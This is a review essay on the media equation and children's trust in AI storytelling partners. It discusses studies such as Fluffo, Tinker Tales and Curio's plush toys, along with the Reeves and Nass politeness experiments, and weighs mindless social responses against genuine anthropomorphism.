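# Children, AI storytellers and the media equation: why a machine seems to listen, and whether children then trust it too much

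## The media equation, AI storytelling and calibrated trust

The media equation is the claim that people apply the same social rules to computers, television and other media that they use with one another. The communication researchers Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, based it on thirty-five studies in which a machine or a screen stood in for a person or a real scene. In one study, people rated a computer more favorably when the same computer asked for the rating. Reeves and Nass thought the claim was true of every group they had tested, including children. They also thought people did not have to believe that a machine has a mind to respond to it socially, since people keep doing so even when they know the response makes no sense.

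"Computers are social actors", or CASA, is the part of the media equation that concerns computers, together with the research programme that tests it. *Talking body*, a 2024 study of artificial agents, describes CASA as narrower than the media equation, limited to technologies that seem to show social cues and some agency. The usual term for the mechanism comes from *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000), which describes people as applying social rules to computers "mindlessly". This means that a cue such as a voice triggers a social response without the person believing that the machine has a mind. Anthropomorphism, by contrast, means attributing human mental capacities to something that is not human. Reeves and Nass considered it rare and did not include it in their explanation.

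This account is hard to apply to young children, because many of them do seem to hold beliefs about the machine. Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, interviewed 5- and 6-year-olds who had told a story together with an animated red panda called Fluffo. The children readily granted Fluffo abilities such as hearing and learning, a kind of judgement psychologists call an attribution. This raises the questions of why children make such attributions and whether a child who thinks the storyteller is listening also believes too much of what it tells them.

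### How a voice storytelling system works

Most of these systems are a chain of separate programs. In *Tinker Tales*, for example, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten children aged 6 to 8 a system to use at home. It has a folding board, toys with chips that a phone can read, and an app that talks.

The app first waits for four seconds of silence to tell that the child has stopped speaking. The room-sized storytelling system in *Storycaster* (2025) waits three seconds, a limit its designers raised because the software was cutting speakers off. Any limit is a compromise, since children pause mid-sentence. One child in the *Tinker Tales* study got as far as "scared and" before the app took its turn and asked what else the lion was. In *Tellimation* (2026), the child holds down a button while talking, so the system doesn't have to guess.

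Speech recognition software then turns the recording into text. The system works from this transcript, so it loses any tone of voice the software does not write down and treats transcription errors as the child's own words.

The system sends the transcript to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations, along with a prompt containing the designers' written instructions. *Tinker Tales* has eight phases, each with its own prompt. In the four phases that build the story, the model drafts a short passage based on the toys the child has scanned, asks questions about it, and rewrites it to include the answers. The prompt printed in *Would you let a humanoid play storytelling with your child?* (2025), for a humanoid robot called iCub, is much stricter, limiting each contribution to fifteen words and the whole story to three steps.

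Finally, a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud, often while an animated character moves its face. *Storycaster* acknowledges that a single speech-to-speech model converses more naturally, but it uses a separate synthesiser because that gives the designers more control. The *Tinker Tales* app switches voice input off while it is talking, so it doesn't pick up anything the child calls out during the story. *Tellimation* reports a median of 5.2 seconds from the release of the button to the reply, which in that system is an animation, and one cycle in twenty takes longer than about fifteen seconds.

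AI storytellers differ in how much of their talk the model generates during the conversation. In *ELLA* (2026), a home robot uses one language model to write a 200-word story and another to add three questions. Only the follow-ups to two of those questions depend on the child's answers. GPT-4 wrote Fluffo's replies, but a researcher read each one before the synthesiser spoke it. Earlier robots and on-screen characters followed scripts, and much of the experimental evidence about children and machines comes from them.

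### Seeming to listen

Several features of AI storytellers give the impression that somebody is listening. Fluffo had an expressive animated face and a light that came on when the speech-to-text software was active. It greeted each child by name and restated the child's ideas as the story went along. The *Tinker Tales* app shows on its screen that it is listening.

These cues differ in what they require of the machine. The light and the face would look the same even if the transcript were nonsense. The system only has to pick up the child's name once, at the start, and can then repeat it indefinitely. A restatement requires more, because the system needs some record of what the child has just said.

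Attentiveness is the appearance that a partner is listening to or looking at the child, while responsiveness is the degree to which the partner's replies depend on what the child has just said or done. A doll that plays recorded phrases while its eyes follow the child's face is attentive but barely responsive. A plain speaker can be highly responsive even though it has no face or light. The measurable part of responsiveness is contingency, the dependence of one party's behaviour on the other's in both timing and content. An instant "wow!" is contingent only in timing, while a fitting answer that arrives after fifteen seconds is contingent only in content.

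*Tinker Tales* built children's ideas into the story. One child decided that the rabbit would scream and wake the dragon, and both things happened in the next version of the passage. When Choi and colleagues coded the children's contributions, they found that the updated story included all the key changes in 90 per cent of cases and some of them in the rest. They think children treated the system as a partner that listened because of how it used their ideas and recovered from mistakes. That is plausible, but the study had no version of the system that ignored the child, so it cannot separate the effect of responsiveness from that of a friendly voice.

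Neither property amounts to understanding, which would mean grasping what a child means. A child in the same study said something about a cave that the software transcribed as "soda", and the model put soda in the cave and asked what the characters would do with it. The reply was contingent, but on the wrong word. When the child objected, the model asked again, which a scripted toy could not have done. The two properties are even further from caring, which would mean that how the child fares matters to the partner. A system can restate a child's idea perfectly without that.

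### Trust, over-trust and the selective-trust test

The terms used to discuss trust in machines come largely from research on adults working with autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of that research, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See treat reliance as a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do.

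Five-year-olds are not good at describing their attitudes, so it is more practical to define trust calibration by behaviour, as the match between how far a child relies on a source and how reliable that source is. Over-trust is relying on a source more than its reliability warrants, and it shows most directly when a child accepts a false statement. For example, a child who believes every answer from a source that is right half the time over-trusts it. A child who ignores a source that is nearly always right is also poorly calibrated, and misses what the source could have taught.

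Lee and See add specificity, the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function of a machine rather than to the whole machine. This matters for AI storytellers because a system that is very good at making up stories about dragons may be unreliable on facts about sharks. A child with well-calibrated trust would need to judge these two abilities separately.

Asking children outright whether they trust a machine is risky, because they may not mean by "trust" what the researcher means. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), school students built their own chatbots. Some of the 10- to 13-year-olds deliberately designed chatbots to give wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what their makers built them to do. This is a sensible use of the word, but it has little to do with believing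 what a chatbot says.

Developmental psychologists mostly get round the problem with the selective-trust test, in which an informant proves right or wrong about familiar things and the child then chooses whether to accept its new claims. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, ran a typical version with 5-year-olds:

1. Two women on a screen name things the child already knows. One gets them right. The other calls a car a "ball" and a dog an "apple".
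2. Two unfamiliar objects appear. Each woman points to a different one and says that it is the "Toma".
3. The experimenter checks that the child remembers which woman pointed to which object, and asks which one is the Toma.

The child has never heard the word, so the main guide is how accurate each woman has been so far. Preschool children tend to side with the one who was right before. To run the test with machines, researchers replace one or both women with a robot or a voice assistant.

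A simpler explanation of the result is that children pay more attention to the accurate speaker and so learn her word better. To test this, Schütte and colleagues also reversed the order. In this version, 42 children heard the conflicting claims about a new word first and found out only afterwards which woman was reliable. Of the 37 who picked a single object, 29 picked the one the reliable woman had named, and 16 of those 29 explained their choice by her reliability. Attention during learning cannot account for that, because neither woman had a record when the children learned the word. This suggests that, at least by the age of five, many children who pass the test are judging the informant.

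The test, though, measures which of two sources a child prefers. A child at home with a storytelling app usually has one source and nobody contradicting it. A child who reliably picks the better of two informants might still believe everything a single bad one says, so a study of over-trust also has to show how children respond to a false statement when they hear only one source.

### What there is to trust in a storyteller

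A child may trust a storyteller in at least three ways, and they don't have to go together.

One kind of trust is believing a factual claim, such as that whales breathe air. *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (2026) is about this kind of trust. In the study, 4- to 6-year-olds preferred a voice assistant's scientific explanations to another child's.

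Another is to follow an instruction or a piece of advice. The mistake then shows up in what the child does, and it can be dangerous even if the child couldn't put the belief behind it into words. In *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025) measured this with people rather than machines, by testing whether children aged 3 to 6 would go off with a stranger who had given them accurate or inaccurate information.

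The last is to treat the storyteller as a confidant. This does not require the storyteller's claims to be true. The child only has to believe that it is kind and will keep secrets. The child may be wrong about the secrets, because *Tinker Tales* has a parent mode that lets adults read transcripts of the sessions. This is a reasonable safety feature, but the transcripts include any secrets the child has told the app.

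Researchers on child–robot interaction make similar distinctions. *Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!*, a 2021 robot study, separates trust in a partner's competence from trust in its warmth and sincerity, and *The Minds That Matter*, from 2025, tests children's willingness to learn words from robots separately from their social trust in them. According to *Child–Robot Relationship Formation*, a 2019 review, whether children trust adults and robots differently depends on how a study measures trust. A finding that children confide in a robot is therefore poor evidence that they believe the facts it tells them.

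Stories complicate the question of trust because most of a story is fiction and cannot be false in the usual sense. A child who goes along with the dragon in the cave, or is frightened of it, hasn't accepted a false statement. Over-trust concerns the claims and advice about the real world that accompany the fiction. The prompt for *ELLA*, for example, requires each story to include a child-friendly definition of a target word, and a wrong definition would mislead the child about English even if an imaginary character gave it. Other claims come up outside the story, as when a child interrupts to ask whether bears really eat honey. Stories can also lead to bad advice. It is harmless for berries to make a rabbit strong in the plot, but not for the storyteller to recommend that the child eat them from the garden.

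It is harder to judge whether children trust the character too much when they believe its claims about itself. The researchers introduced Fluffo as living in the nearby mountains and encouraged children to ask about its favourite food. No answer could be both in character and true. It would be odd to call a child over-trusting for accepting the answer "bamboo", but less odd if the child believed that Fluffo would be lonely after the session.

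### Three explanations

There are three competing explanations for why children say that an AI storytelling partner hears, understands and learns. According to the media equation, a voice and the rhythm of turn-taking trigger the social rules children use with people, without any belief that the machine has a mind. A second explanation is that children correctly notice that the system's replies depend on what they have just said. A third is that children believe the machine has a mind, or knowingly pretend it does, much as they do with a doll.

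## What children attribute to an AI storytelling partner

The most detailed figures on what children attribute to an AI storyteller come from the Fluffo study. Kim and colleagues recruited 23 children aged 5 and 6. Only two had used an AI chatbot before, although 21 had used a smart speaker. Each child spent five minutes drawing a picture with a parent, to have something to tell a story about, and then told stories in three sessions of up to ten minutes. The first two sessions were with Fluffo alone and with the parent alone, in an order that varied from child to child. The third was always with both.

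### Scores for Fluffo and for a parent

After the last session, a researcher asked the child 25 yes-or-no questions, covering both Fluffo and the parent. The questions are split evenly across five domains, and each yes earns a point. More than half the children had answers missing on intentions and desires, so Kim and colleagues left that domain out. The scores for the other four come from 20 or 21 children.

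| Domain | Examples | Fluffo: mean out of 5 | Fluffo: lowest and highest score | Parent: mean out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptive | seeing, hearing | 4.00 | 2 and 5 | 4.95 |
| Emotive | happiness, sadness | 3.57 | 0 and 5 | 4.86 |
| Imaginative | pretending, joking | 3.71 | 1 and 5 | 4.57 |
| Epistemic | understanding, learning | 4.44 | 2 and 5 | 4.85 |

These 5-year-olds seem to have granted Fluffo most of what they granted a parent, but somewhat less in every domain. The gap was widest for emotions, at 1.29 points, and narrowest for understanding and learning, at 0.41. This may mean that 5-year-olds distinguish between a partner that understands and one that feels, but the test of whether the gap differs between domains just missed significance (p = 0.065, where the usual threshold is 0.05). The parents' scores were also so close to the maximum that they had little room to vary.

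Kim and colleagues think the high scores reflect what Fluffo did. It made up whole stories and asked follow-up questions, which could make it seem to be learning, and its moving face could make it seem to be perceiving.

Some of the yes answers are defensible, since the software did pick up the children's speech. But hearing is only one of several perceptive abilities on the list, and a mean of 4 out of 5 implies that many children also thought Fluffo had senses that a speech-to-text program doesn't have.

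The attribution scores had no clear connection with how the children behaved. Kim and colleagues divided the number of exchanges in each session by its length, and found that children exchanged turns with their parent more than four times as often as with Fluffo. Children who attributed more to Fluffo did not reliably talk with it more. Of the 19 children who named a favourite session, eight chose Fluffo alone, seven chose Fluffo with the parent and four chose the parent alone. When asked whom they would like to tell a story with next time, half of the 20 who answered wanted both Fluffo and their parent. Neither choice was related to the attribution scores.

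With so few children, these null results are only weak evidence against a link. In the joint session, the estimated association between attributions and turn-taking was large, but an estimate of that size can easily arise by chance when four scores are fitted to 18 children.

### Brain activity with and without a parent

During the stories, the children wore a cap that shines near-infrared light through the scalp and measures changes in blood oxygen, a rough sign of brain activity. Eighteen children gave usable recordings. Kim and colleagues were especially interested in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that tends to be active when people work out what someone else knows or intends.

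When children were alone with Fluffo, those who thought it could see and hear more tended to show more activity on the right side of this region than other children (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match), but when the parent joined in, they tended to show less than the others (−0.66). With the parent alone, activity was unrelated to the perceptive scores.

Kim and colleagues suggest that a child who believes Fluffo can perceive will try harder to guess what it means or wants, and that a parent makes this easier by explaining odd replies. This result would be important if it held up, because the media equation does not require a child to think about the machine's mind at all.

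Researchers also link the prefrontal cortex to self-control and regulating emotion, so activity there doesn't prove that a child was thinking about a mind. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity alone could have lowered the activity, because the joint session always came last, when the children already knew Fluffo.

The way they calculated activity raises a further problem. They describe the baseline as the child's average over all three sessions, so a child who is above average in one session has to be below average in at least one other. Activity in the session with the parent alone showed no relation to the perceptive scores, so a positive correlation for Fluffo alone more or less forces a negative one for the joint session. The two correlations are nearly equal and opposite, and may well be a single finding. If so, there is little independent evidence that the parent's presence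 had a calming effect.

Children with more activity in this region while alone with Fluffo also tended to report being more scared (a correlation of 0.59). This result was exploratory and wasn't corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the children were barely scared, with an average rating of 1.27 on a scale that started at 1. They gave that rating after all three sessions were over, so it's hard to say which session it describes.

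### How much the scores can bear

A yes-or-no question from a friendly adult encourages children to say yes, and every yes raises the score on this questionnaire. The children did not agree with everything, because they gave Fluffo lower scores than their parents and at least one child said it had none of the five emotions. But a tendency to agree could still account for some of the 4.00 for perception, and we can't tell from the study how much.

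Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare Fluffo with something less humanlike. Without that comparison, the scores fit all three explanations about equally well. Fluffo's 4.00 for perception would look unremarkable if the same children had given a teddy bear 3.5, and the face and name would look irrelevant if a plain speaker running the same software had also scored 4.00.

It is also unclear whether the children were answering about the character or the computer. They had met Fluffo as a red panda from the mountains, and a red panda can see, hear and be sad. A child who says yes may be describing the character, as one might say that Winnie-the-Pooh likes honey, without holding any view about the computer.

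Each child answered the interview questions after a joint session of up to ten minutes with Fluffo and a parent. The parent may have explained what the chatbot was or played along with it. Either could have shifted the child's answers, so the scores aren't quite a child's unaided view.

The scores also reflect a researcher's screening of Fluffo's replies, which a child would not have at home. The families were not typical either, since all the children were white and most of the parents had at least a bachelor's degree.

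Kim and colleagues did not measure trust, so their scores cannot show whether a child who says Fluffo understands and learns would also believe what it says about whales.

### Friend, helper, pupil or mentor

Other studies asked children what sort of partner the machine was to them, or tried to infer it. In *Tinker Tales*, Choi and colleagues gave the ten children a questionnaire about AI in general before they used the app. Four said AI was a computer, three a friend and three a robot. Four thought it could feel happy or sad, and four thought it could love people like family. When asked how AI works, three chose "it listens like a person", two chose the answer that it changes words into numbers, and three didn't know.

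These children held such views before the app had responded to anything they said, so its responsiveness cannot be the source, but earlier experience with other talking devices might be. They also seem to have been less ready to attribute emotions than the children who met Fluffo, who said yes to more than three of the five emotive questions on average. This could be because the *Tinker Tales* children were a little older, at 6 to 8, or because they were asked about AI in general rather than about a panda that had just greeted them by name.

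Six of the ten filled in an optional survey after the storytelling. Three said the AI felt like a friend, two like a helper or tool, and one like a teacher. I would not conclude much from this even if the sample were larger, because several survey questions call the app "the AI friend". Saying that the AI felt like a friend is also a weaker claim than saying it was one.

Ong, De Jesus and colleagues (2025), in *Shared storytelling with a virtual learning companion*, studied 44 children aged 7 to 11 who made up stories with an agent called Orsen. Orsen followed hand-written rules rather than a large language model, and its understanding was poor. Eleven children spoke to it through a smart speaker and the rest typed. Its designers gave it several ways of seeming to listen, such as saying "I see" or repeating the child's last sentence.

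From the logs and their own observations, Ong and colleagues drew four composite portraits of children, each with a different idea of what Orsen was:

- A confident storyteller treats Orsen as a younger child to be taught, and puts up with its questions.
- A talkative child with only a vague story in mind treats it as a peer of the same age who might have ideas.
- A shy child who has a story but gets stuck uses it as a guide to what to say next.
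- A quiet child with no story at all looks to it as a mentor, and relaxes when it makes mistakes.

If these portraits are right, the role depends on both what the child needs and how the machine behaves. But the portraits are interpretations by Ong and colleagues, who did not check whether independent coders would agree. One version of Orsen also asked children to teach it about words, so the role of pupil was partly built in. The children rated statements such as whether they could talk to Orsen as they would to a classmate, but the article does not report the scores.

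*Collaborative Storytelling between Robot and Child* (Sun, Leite and colleagues, 2017), an earlier experiment from Disney Research, studied 78 children aged 4 to 10. Their storytelling partner was an adult standing in for a future robot, so the experiment is not evidence on the same point. About once a minute the adult added something to the child's story, such as a kitten or a magic potion. For half the children, the adult tied the addition to the plot so far. For the others, the adult just said something like "Let's include a kitten", which a robot could do without understanding anything the child said.

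The children enjoyed both versions about equally, and most gave the top rating. Those who heard the unconnected prompts talked for longer, averaging 11.8 seconds per reply against 6.3. Sun and colleagues think a connected prompt is harder to answer because the child has to fit someone else's idea into the story. They did not ask the children what they thought their partner could hear or understand, so the experiment cannot show what children attribute to a machine. It does suggest that enjoyment and talkativeness are poor substitutes for asking, since neither was noticeably lower when the partner ignored the plot.

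*Persistent Memory in Repeated Child-Robot Conversations*, a companion study by Leite, Pereira and Lehman, did use a robot, which a hidden person operated. It analysed 67 children aged 4 to 10, who each talked with the robot four times between other activities. The robot showed no memory with some children and referred back to earlier conversations with others. With a third group it also volunteered opinions that matched ratings the child had given elsewhere, for example by hoping that the child's chosen superhero was in the story. Children in the third group were the most likely to pick it as the most intelligent of the robots they had met, and this effect was clearer among older children. Younger children showed more positive emotion with the version that showed no memory. So displaying memory can make a robot seem more intelligent, at least to older children, without making the conversation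 more pleasant for everyone.

### When the machine responds badly

Breakdowns are useful evidence because they show what children say about a partner when its replies no longer fit. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) describes two sessions at the University of Washington in October 2025. Eight children aged 6 to 11 played with Curio's plush toys, which run on large language models.

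The children began much as they might with a new classmate, by asking the toys for their names, birthdays and favourite colours. When one toy said its favourite number was seven, the children squealed and a girl hugged it. She was disappointed that another toy had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to call. The adults may have encouraged some of this sociability, as they had prompts ready for children who were stuck, including "Introduce yourself to one of the AI toys".

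Storytelling went badly. A girl whom Dangol and colleagues call Nina asked her toy for a story and later told it to continue, but it stayed silent or asked what she would like to do today. She shook the toy, asked whether it was awake and tried again, then concluded that "this thing does not work". A boy called Elias had trouble stopping his toy, which responded to "go to sleep" but not to "go to bed". He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

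Ong and colleagues report that when Orsen gave irrelevant replies, some children decided that it needed help and patiently told the story again. Others decided that it wasn't listening and carried on without it, as one child did when Orsen treated the word "I" as a character and asked "How old is I?" In *Tinker Tales*, where the app could act on corrections, children tended to correct it. One objected that the turtle was a baby turtle, not a kid turtle.

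In all three studies, whether a child treated the machine as listening depended partly on its replies. This gives some support to the idea that children notice responsiveness, but it is far from proof, because the Curio toys also talked over the children, sent them to a phone app and played songs they didn't want. Two boys said that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, interrupted less and responded faster, and one of them thought an Alexa inside a stuffed toy would be fine. That suggests the problem was the timing and interruptions more than the plush body, although it is only one child's opinion.

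"Didn't listen" is also an ambiguous complaint. Adults say it about children who heard but disobeyed, and sometimes about a malfunctioning printer. Joon, another boy in the sessions, drew his toy in water as a "timeout" because it "did not work" and "did not listen". He apparently saw no need to choose between treating it as a broken appliance and treating it as a naughty child.

As the sessions went on, several children began to test and tease the toys. They gave them harder and harder sums and cheered when one failed. Elias told his toy that he was smarter than it was, and when it cheerfully agreed, he called it "fake". Others called the toys ugly or dumb and joked about throwing one in the ocean. When Joon talked about killing his toy, Grok, it misheard this as "killing rocks" and kept chatting.

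The university's own account, UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), presents this hostility as a response to the toys' failures. Dangol and colleagues put at least as much weight on the toys' constant good humour, which taught the children that insults had no consequences. Both explanations are plausible, and the sessions included no toy that worked better or was less agreeable for comparison. The children also had friends watching, which gave them a reason to insult the toys whatever they believed about the toys' minds.

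Children sometimes kept treating the toy as a social partner after it disappointed them. In a separate activity, the children completed comic strips about what a toy might do next, including one in which it gives away a child's secret. Elias drew himself angry and then threw the toy in the trash. Ivy, the girl who had wanted the phone number, thought it should apologise, and planned to leave it alone in the playroom and tell it no more secrets.

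## First view: children apply human social rules without thinking

Ivy's idea that the toy owed her an apology would not have surprised Reeves and Nass. They argue that when a machine breaks a social rule, people take offence as they would at a rude person, rather than seeing a technical fault. In one of their examples, a bug made an on-screen character vanish, and users were disturbed because they felt the character had left in anger.

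Reeves and Nass think this happens because the human brain evolved in a world where anything that behaved socially was a person. It was always safe to treat whatever seemed to be a person as one, so people came to do it automatically. They can remind themselves that a machine is only a machine, but this takes effort and is hard to keep up, especially when they are tired or distracted. Reeves and Nass describe how the entertainer Shari Lewis took her puppet Lamb Chop to a US Congress hearing on television violence. After the puppet made a statement, a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop, and none of the senators laughed right away.

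On this account, even educated adults treat machines the way a child does when chatting with Fluffo, so the child's behavior is not due to immaturity.

### Swapping a person for a computer

Reeves and Nass take an established finding about how people treat each other and replace one of the people with a computer. For example, if people like others who praise them, even when the praise is undeserved, they should also like a computer that praises them. Reeves and Nass then rerun the original experiment with a computer in that person's place to see whether the rule still holds.

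Their best-known example is about politeness. People give kinder and less varied answers to someone who asks about himself than to a third party who asks about him. For example, people tell a mayor who asks "How am I doing?" that he is doing well, but give a pollster a range of opinions about him. To test whether people are also polite to computers in this way, Reeves and Nass had 22 people learn facts about American life from a computer that displayed only text and buttons.

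1. The computer presented twenty facts and asked after each one how much the person already knew about it. It was supposedly choosing further facts to suit, but everyone got the same facts in the same order.
2. It gave the person a test, marked the answers and announced that it had done a great job.
3. Half the participants then rated its performance on that same computer. The other half answered the same questions on a different computer across the room.

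Those who answered on the same computer rated it higher on 20 of 22 adjectives, such as "friendly" and "competent", and their ratings varied less. The groups differed only in which computer people answered on, so politeness is a reasonable explanation. The 20 results are weaker evidence than 20 separate findings would be, because they came from the same few people, and someone who calls a computer friendly will probably call it helpful too. But Reeves and Nass got the same pattern when the comparison group used a paper questionnaire, and again when the computers spoke aloud, though speech made people no more polite than text did.

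Afterwards, Reeves and Nass explained their prediction to the participants, who all said that they had not changed their answers to be polite to a computer and never would.

The flattery experiment used the same method. A computer praised some people for their problem-solving and criticised others, regardless of how well they had done. As Reeves and Nass would expect, the people it praised liked it better and found it more helpful.

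An experiment on teams is more relevant to trust because it measured whether people changed their minds. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) asked 56 students to rank twelve items, such as a flashlight and a quart of water, by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student discussed the items with a computer and then ranked them again. The program based its ranking on the student's own, so that the two rankings differed by the same amount for every student, and it gave everyone the same information.

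Nass and colleagues told half the students that they belonged to the "blue team" along with the "blue computer". This label made no detectable difference. Separately, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. These students felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) credits this experiment with showing that people favour a computer labelled as a teammate, but the effect came from the shared evaluation.

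The students weren't necessarily responding socially. Their marks depended on the computer's answers, which gave them a practical reason to study its arguments closely.

A later team experiment had the opposite result. In *The Media Equation and team formation*, Johnson and Gardner (2007) tested sixty students, some of whom worked in a team that included a computer. Experienced computer users in that team rated the computer's information lower than other experienced users did, and moved their rankings away from it. Johnson and Gardner compare this to the "black sheep" effect, in which people judge a disappointing member of their own group more harshly than an outsider, and they count it as support for the media equation. They may be right, but if agreeing more with a computer teammate and agreeing less both count as human social behaviour, it is hard to say what result would refute the theory.

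### Cues and scripts

Nass and Moon explain these results with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) varied whether the wording of a request made sense, to test whether people respond without attending to its meaning. Nass and Moon think people respond to computers in much the same way, by following a script. A script is a person's stored knowledge of how a familiar kind of encounter goes, such as ordering a beer at a bar.

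Computers offer some of the cues that people usually get from other people. Johnson and Gardner list the cues in Nass and Moon's account: computers use words, respond based on several earlier inputs, and fill roles that people used to fill, such as tutor. These cues trigger a script, which directs a person's attention to whatever fits it and away from everything else. The person is then polite without considering whether politeness makes sense.

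A role alone can affect how people judge information. Nass and Moon describe studies in which people thought a television set labelled a "specialist" provided better content than one labelled a "generalist". The "blue team" label had no such effect, so what a label implies about the machine seems to matter.

This explanation is compatible with the one about evolution, but it has different implications for children. If evolution built the response into the brain, a 5-year-old should already have most of it. But if the response depends on scripts that people have practised until they need no thought, a 5-year-old should have only some of them. Children of that age have been taking turns in conversation for years, but many still need an adult to remind them to say thank you. Johnson and Gardner offer some support for the role of practice. In an earlier experiment with Wiles, they found that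 experienced computer users responded to a computer's flattery as people do to human flattery, while inexperienced users did not. They suggest that practice makes people less attentive at the keyboard and so more likely to respond mindlessly, although they acknowledge there is very little evidence for this.

Nass and Moon also require a machine to have "enough" social cues without saying how many, as Gambino and colleagues point out. On Gambino and colleagues' reading, the machine must also seem to be the source of a message and not just a channel for it, as a telephone is, so a stapler with googly eyes would not qualify.

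### Ignorance and the programmer

Reeves and Nass chose participants who used computers every day, many of whom wrote their own programs, so that the results couldn't be explained by a poor understanding of computers. Such people would know that computers have no feelings, so Nass and Moon reject anthropomorphism as an explanation. By anthropomorphism they mean a sincere belief that the computer deserves human treatment. They also rule out the affection people have for a cherished object, such as a car they have named, because the participants had no history with these particular computers. In an early talk on the experiments, *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) still described the behaviour of experienced users as anthropomorphism.

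Another objection is that people are being polite to the programmer. Reeves and Nass asked the participants, and none said they had been thinking of the programmer. Those who used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both, so politeness to the programmer should have made them equally kind on both machines. Sundar and Nass (2000) tested the objection more directly in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. They gave everyone the same interaction, but told some people that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which would be odd if people always had the programmer in mind.

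This answers the objection well, but it also means that people's beliefs about their partner affect how they treat it. Johnson and Gardner review several experiments that compared a supposed computer with a supposed person. Most found the same kind of response to both, but a stronger one to the person. In one, by Morkes, Kernal and Nass, people made as many jokes to the "computer" as to the "person", but showed more amusement and made more sociable remarks with the "person". People may not need to believe that their partner is a person to respond socially, but the belief seems to strengthen their response. A child who thinks that Fluffo has a mind might therefore respond more strongly than an adult who doesn't.

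Neither answer applies easily to children. Reeves and Nass dealt with ignorance by recruiting experts, which isn't possible with 5-year-olds. A young child is unlikely to be thinking of the programmer, but one who has made video calls might suppose that somebody is talking through the machine, so researchers would have to ask children whether they think this.

### Predictions for an AI storyteller

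If Reeves and Nass are right, a child should apply the rules of human conversation to an AI storyteller, whatever the child believes about it. The simplest prediction is that the child will take turns, waiting while the storyteller talks and answering its questions, and will resent interruptions. The complaints about the Curio toys fit this prediction, although people also get annoyed with slow software.

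Politeness would be easy to test. If Fluffo asked "Did you like my story?", children should answer more kindly than if a stranger asked them in another room. For the same reason, Reeves and Nass advise companies not to let a product ask for its own evaluation. They add that people want to be polite to an interviewer who has helped them use the product, and recommend asking people to compare two products instead. This is a reason to be wary of children's high ratings of storytelling systems, since the person asking is often the one who introduced the system.

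On this view, a child would also defer to a storyteller that plays a teacher, much as adults thought better of the specialist television. Calling the storyteller a friend might not have the same effect, since the label "blue team" made no difference in the team experiment. That experiment suggests it may matter more that the child and the machine make the story together and share in how well it turns out.

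Children's deference to a machine matters more when the machine can be wrong. Reeves and Nass discuss the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation, the first of which is to say things that are true, and they thought this was the one rule computers followed pretty well. That was reasonable in 1996, when a computer tutor mostly displayed facts somebody had typed in, but a large language model can make things up. A child who expects the truth from a storyteller, as people normally do from each other, will sometimes accept something false.

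Two recent papers apply the theory to language models. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) argues that when a model mirrors a user's language, it seems to respond as a partner would, and the user comes to trust it as a result. Fluffo does a simple version of this mirroring when it restates children's ideas. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) accepts that people's baseline response to a chatbot can be social, but notes that the original experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules. Those experiments are a poor guide to how children respond to a storyteller that remembers earlier sessions.

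The Fluffo study weakly supports the prediction that behaviour doesn't depend on belief, because it found no clear link between children's attributions and how much they talked.

### When a child says "it can hear me"

What children say about Fluffo is harder to explain with the media equation. Reeves and Nass wanted to explain why adults treat a computer socially while denying that it has feelings. Those denials show that social behaviour doesn't require belief. A 5-year-old who says that Fluffo can hear and be sad makes no such denial, so the child's politeness might come from a sincere belief that somebody is there.

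Reeves and Nass begin their book with preschoolers, many of whom say that a bag of popcorn shown on television will spill if someone turns the set upside down. They present this as a confusion that people expect children to outgrow, and argue that social responses to media are different because they persist in adults who know better. They also warn that asking people about these responses is unreliable, because the responses are not conscious. By that standard, a child's answers about what Fluffo can hear don't confirm the media equation or count much against it.

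In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) try to close this gap by combining mindlessness with anthropomorphism. They propose that people can attribute human qualities to a machine mindlessly or mindfully, depending largely on its cues. A face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape are "primary" cues, and any one of them can provoke a social response. Size, movement, a mechanical voice and the use of language are "secondary" cues, which are weaker. A machine with several primary cues should make people anthropomorphise it mindlessly. When a toy has few cues, a child has to anthropomorphise it deliberately, for instance by imagining that two dolls are talking to each other.

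On this proposal, the children's attributions to Fluffo were probably mindless because it had a voice, a moving face and the shape of a red panda, while the same answers about a plain box would have taken more imagination. Some evidence suggests that mindless anthropomorphism exists. In an experiment described in *Anthropomorphism of computers* (2012), researchers varied whether a health website had a humanlike agent and how interactive the site was. They found signs that people judged the site in human terms without consciously considering it human, and that this had implications for how credible they found its information.

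But calling a website friendly may be only a manner of speaking, whereas saying that it can hear is a claim about what the machine can do, and a child might act on that claim by whispering. Xu, Chen and Huang (2022) also note mixed findings on whether mindlessness or anthropomorphism drives social responses. The ranking of cues is questionable too, because plain text made people as polite as speech did in the original experiments. Lombard and Xu allow that some people may respond mindlessly to a machine with few cues, or mindfully to one with many, so a contrary result would be only weak evidence against their proposal.

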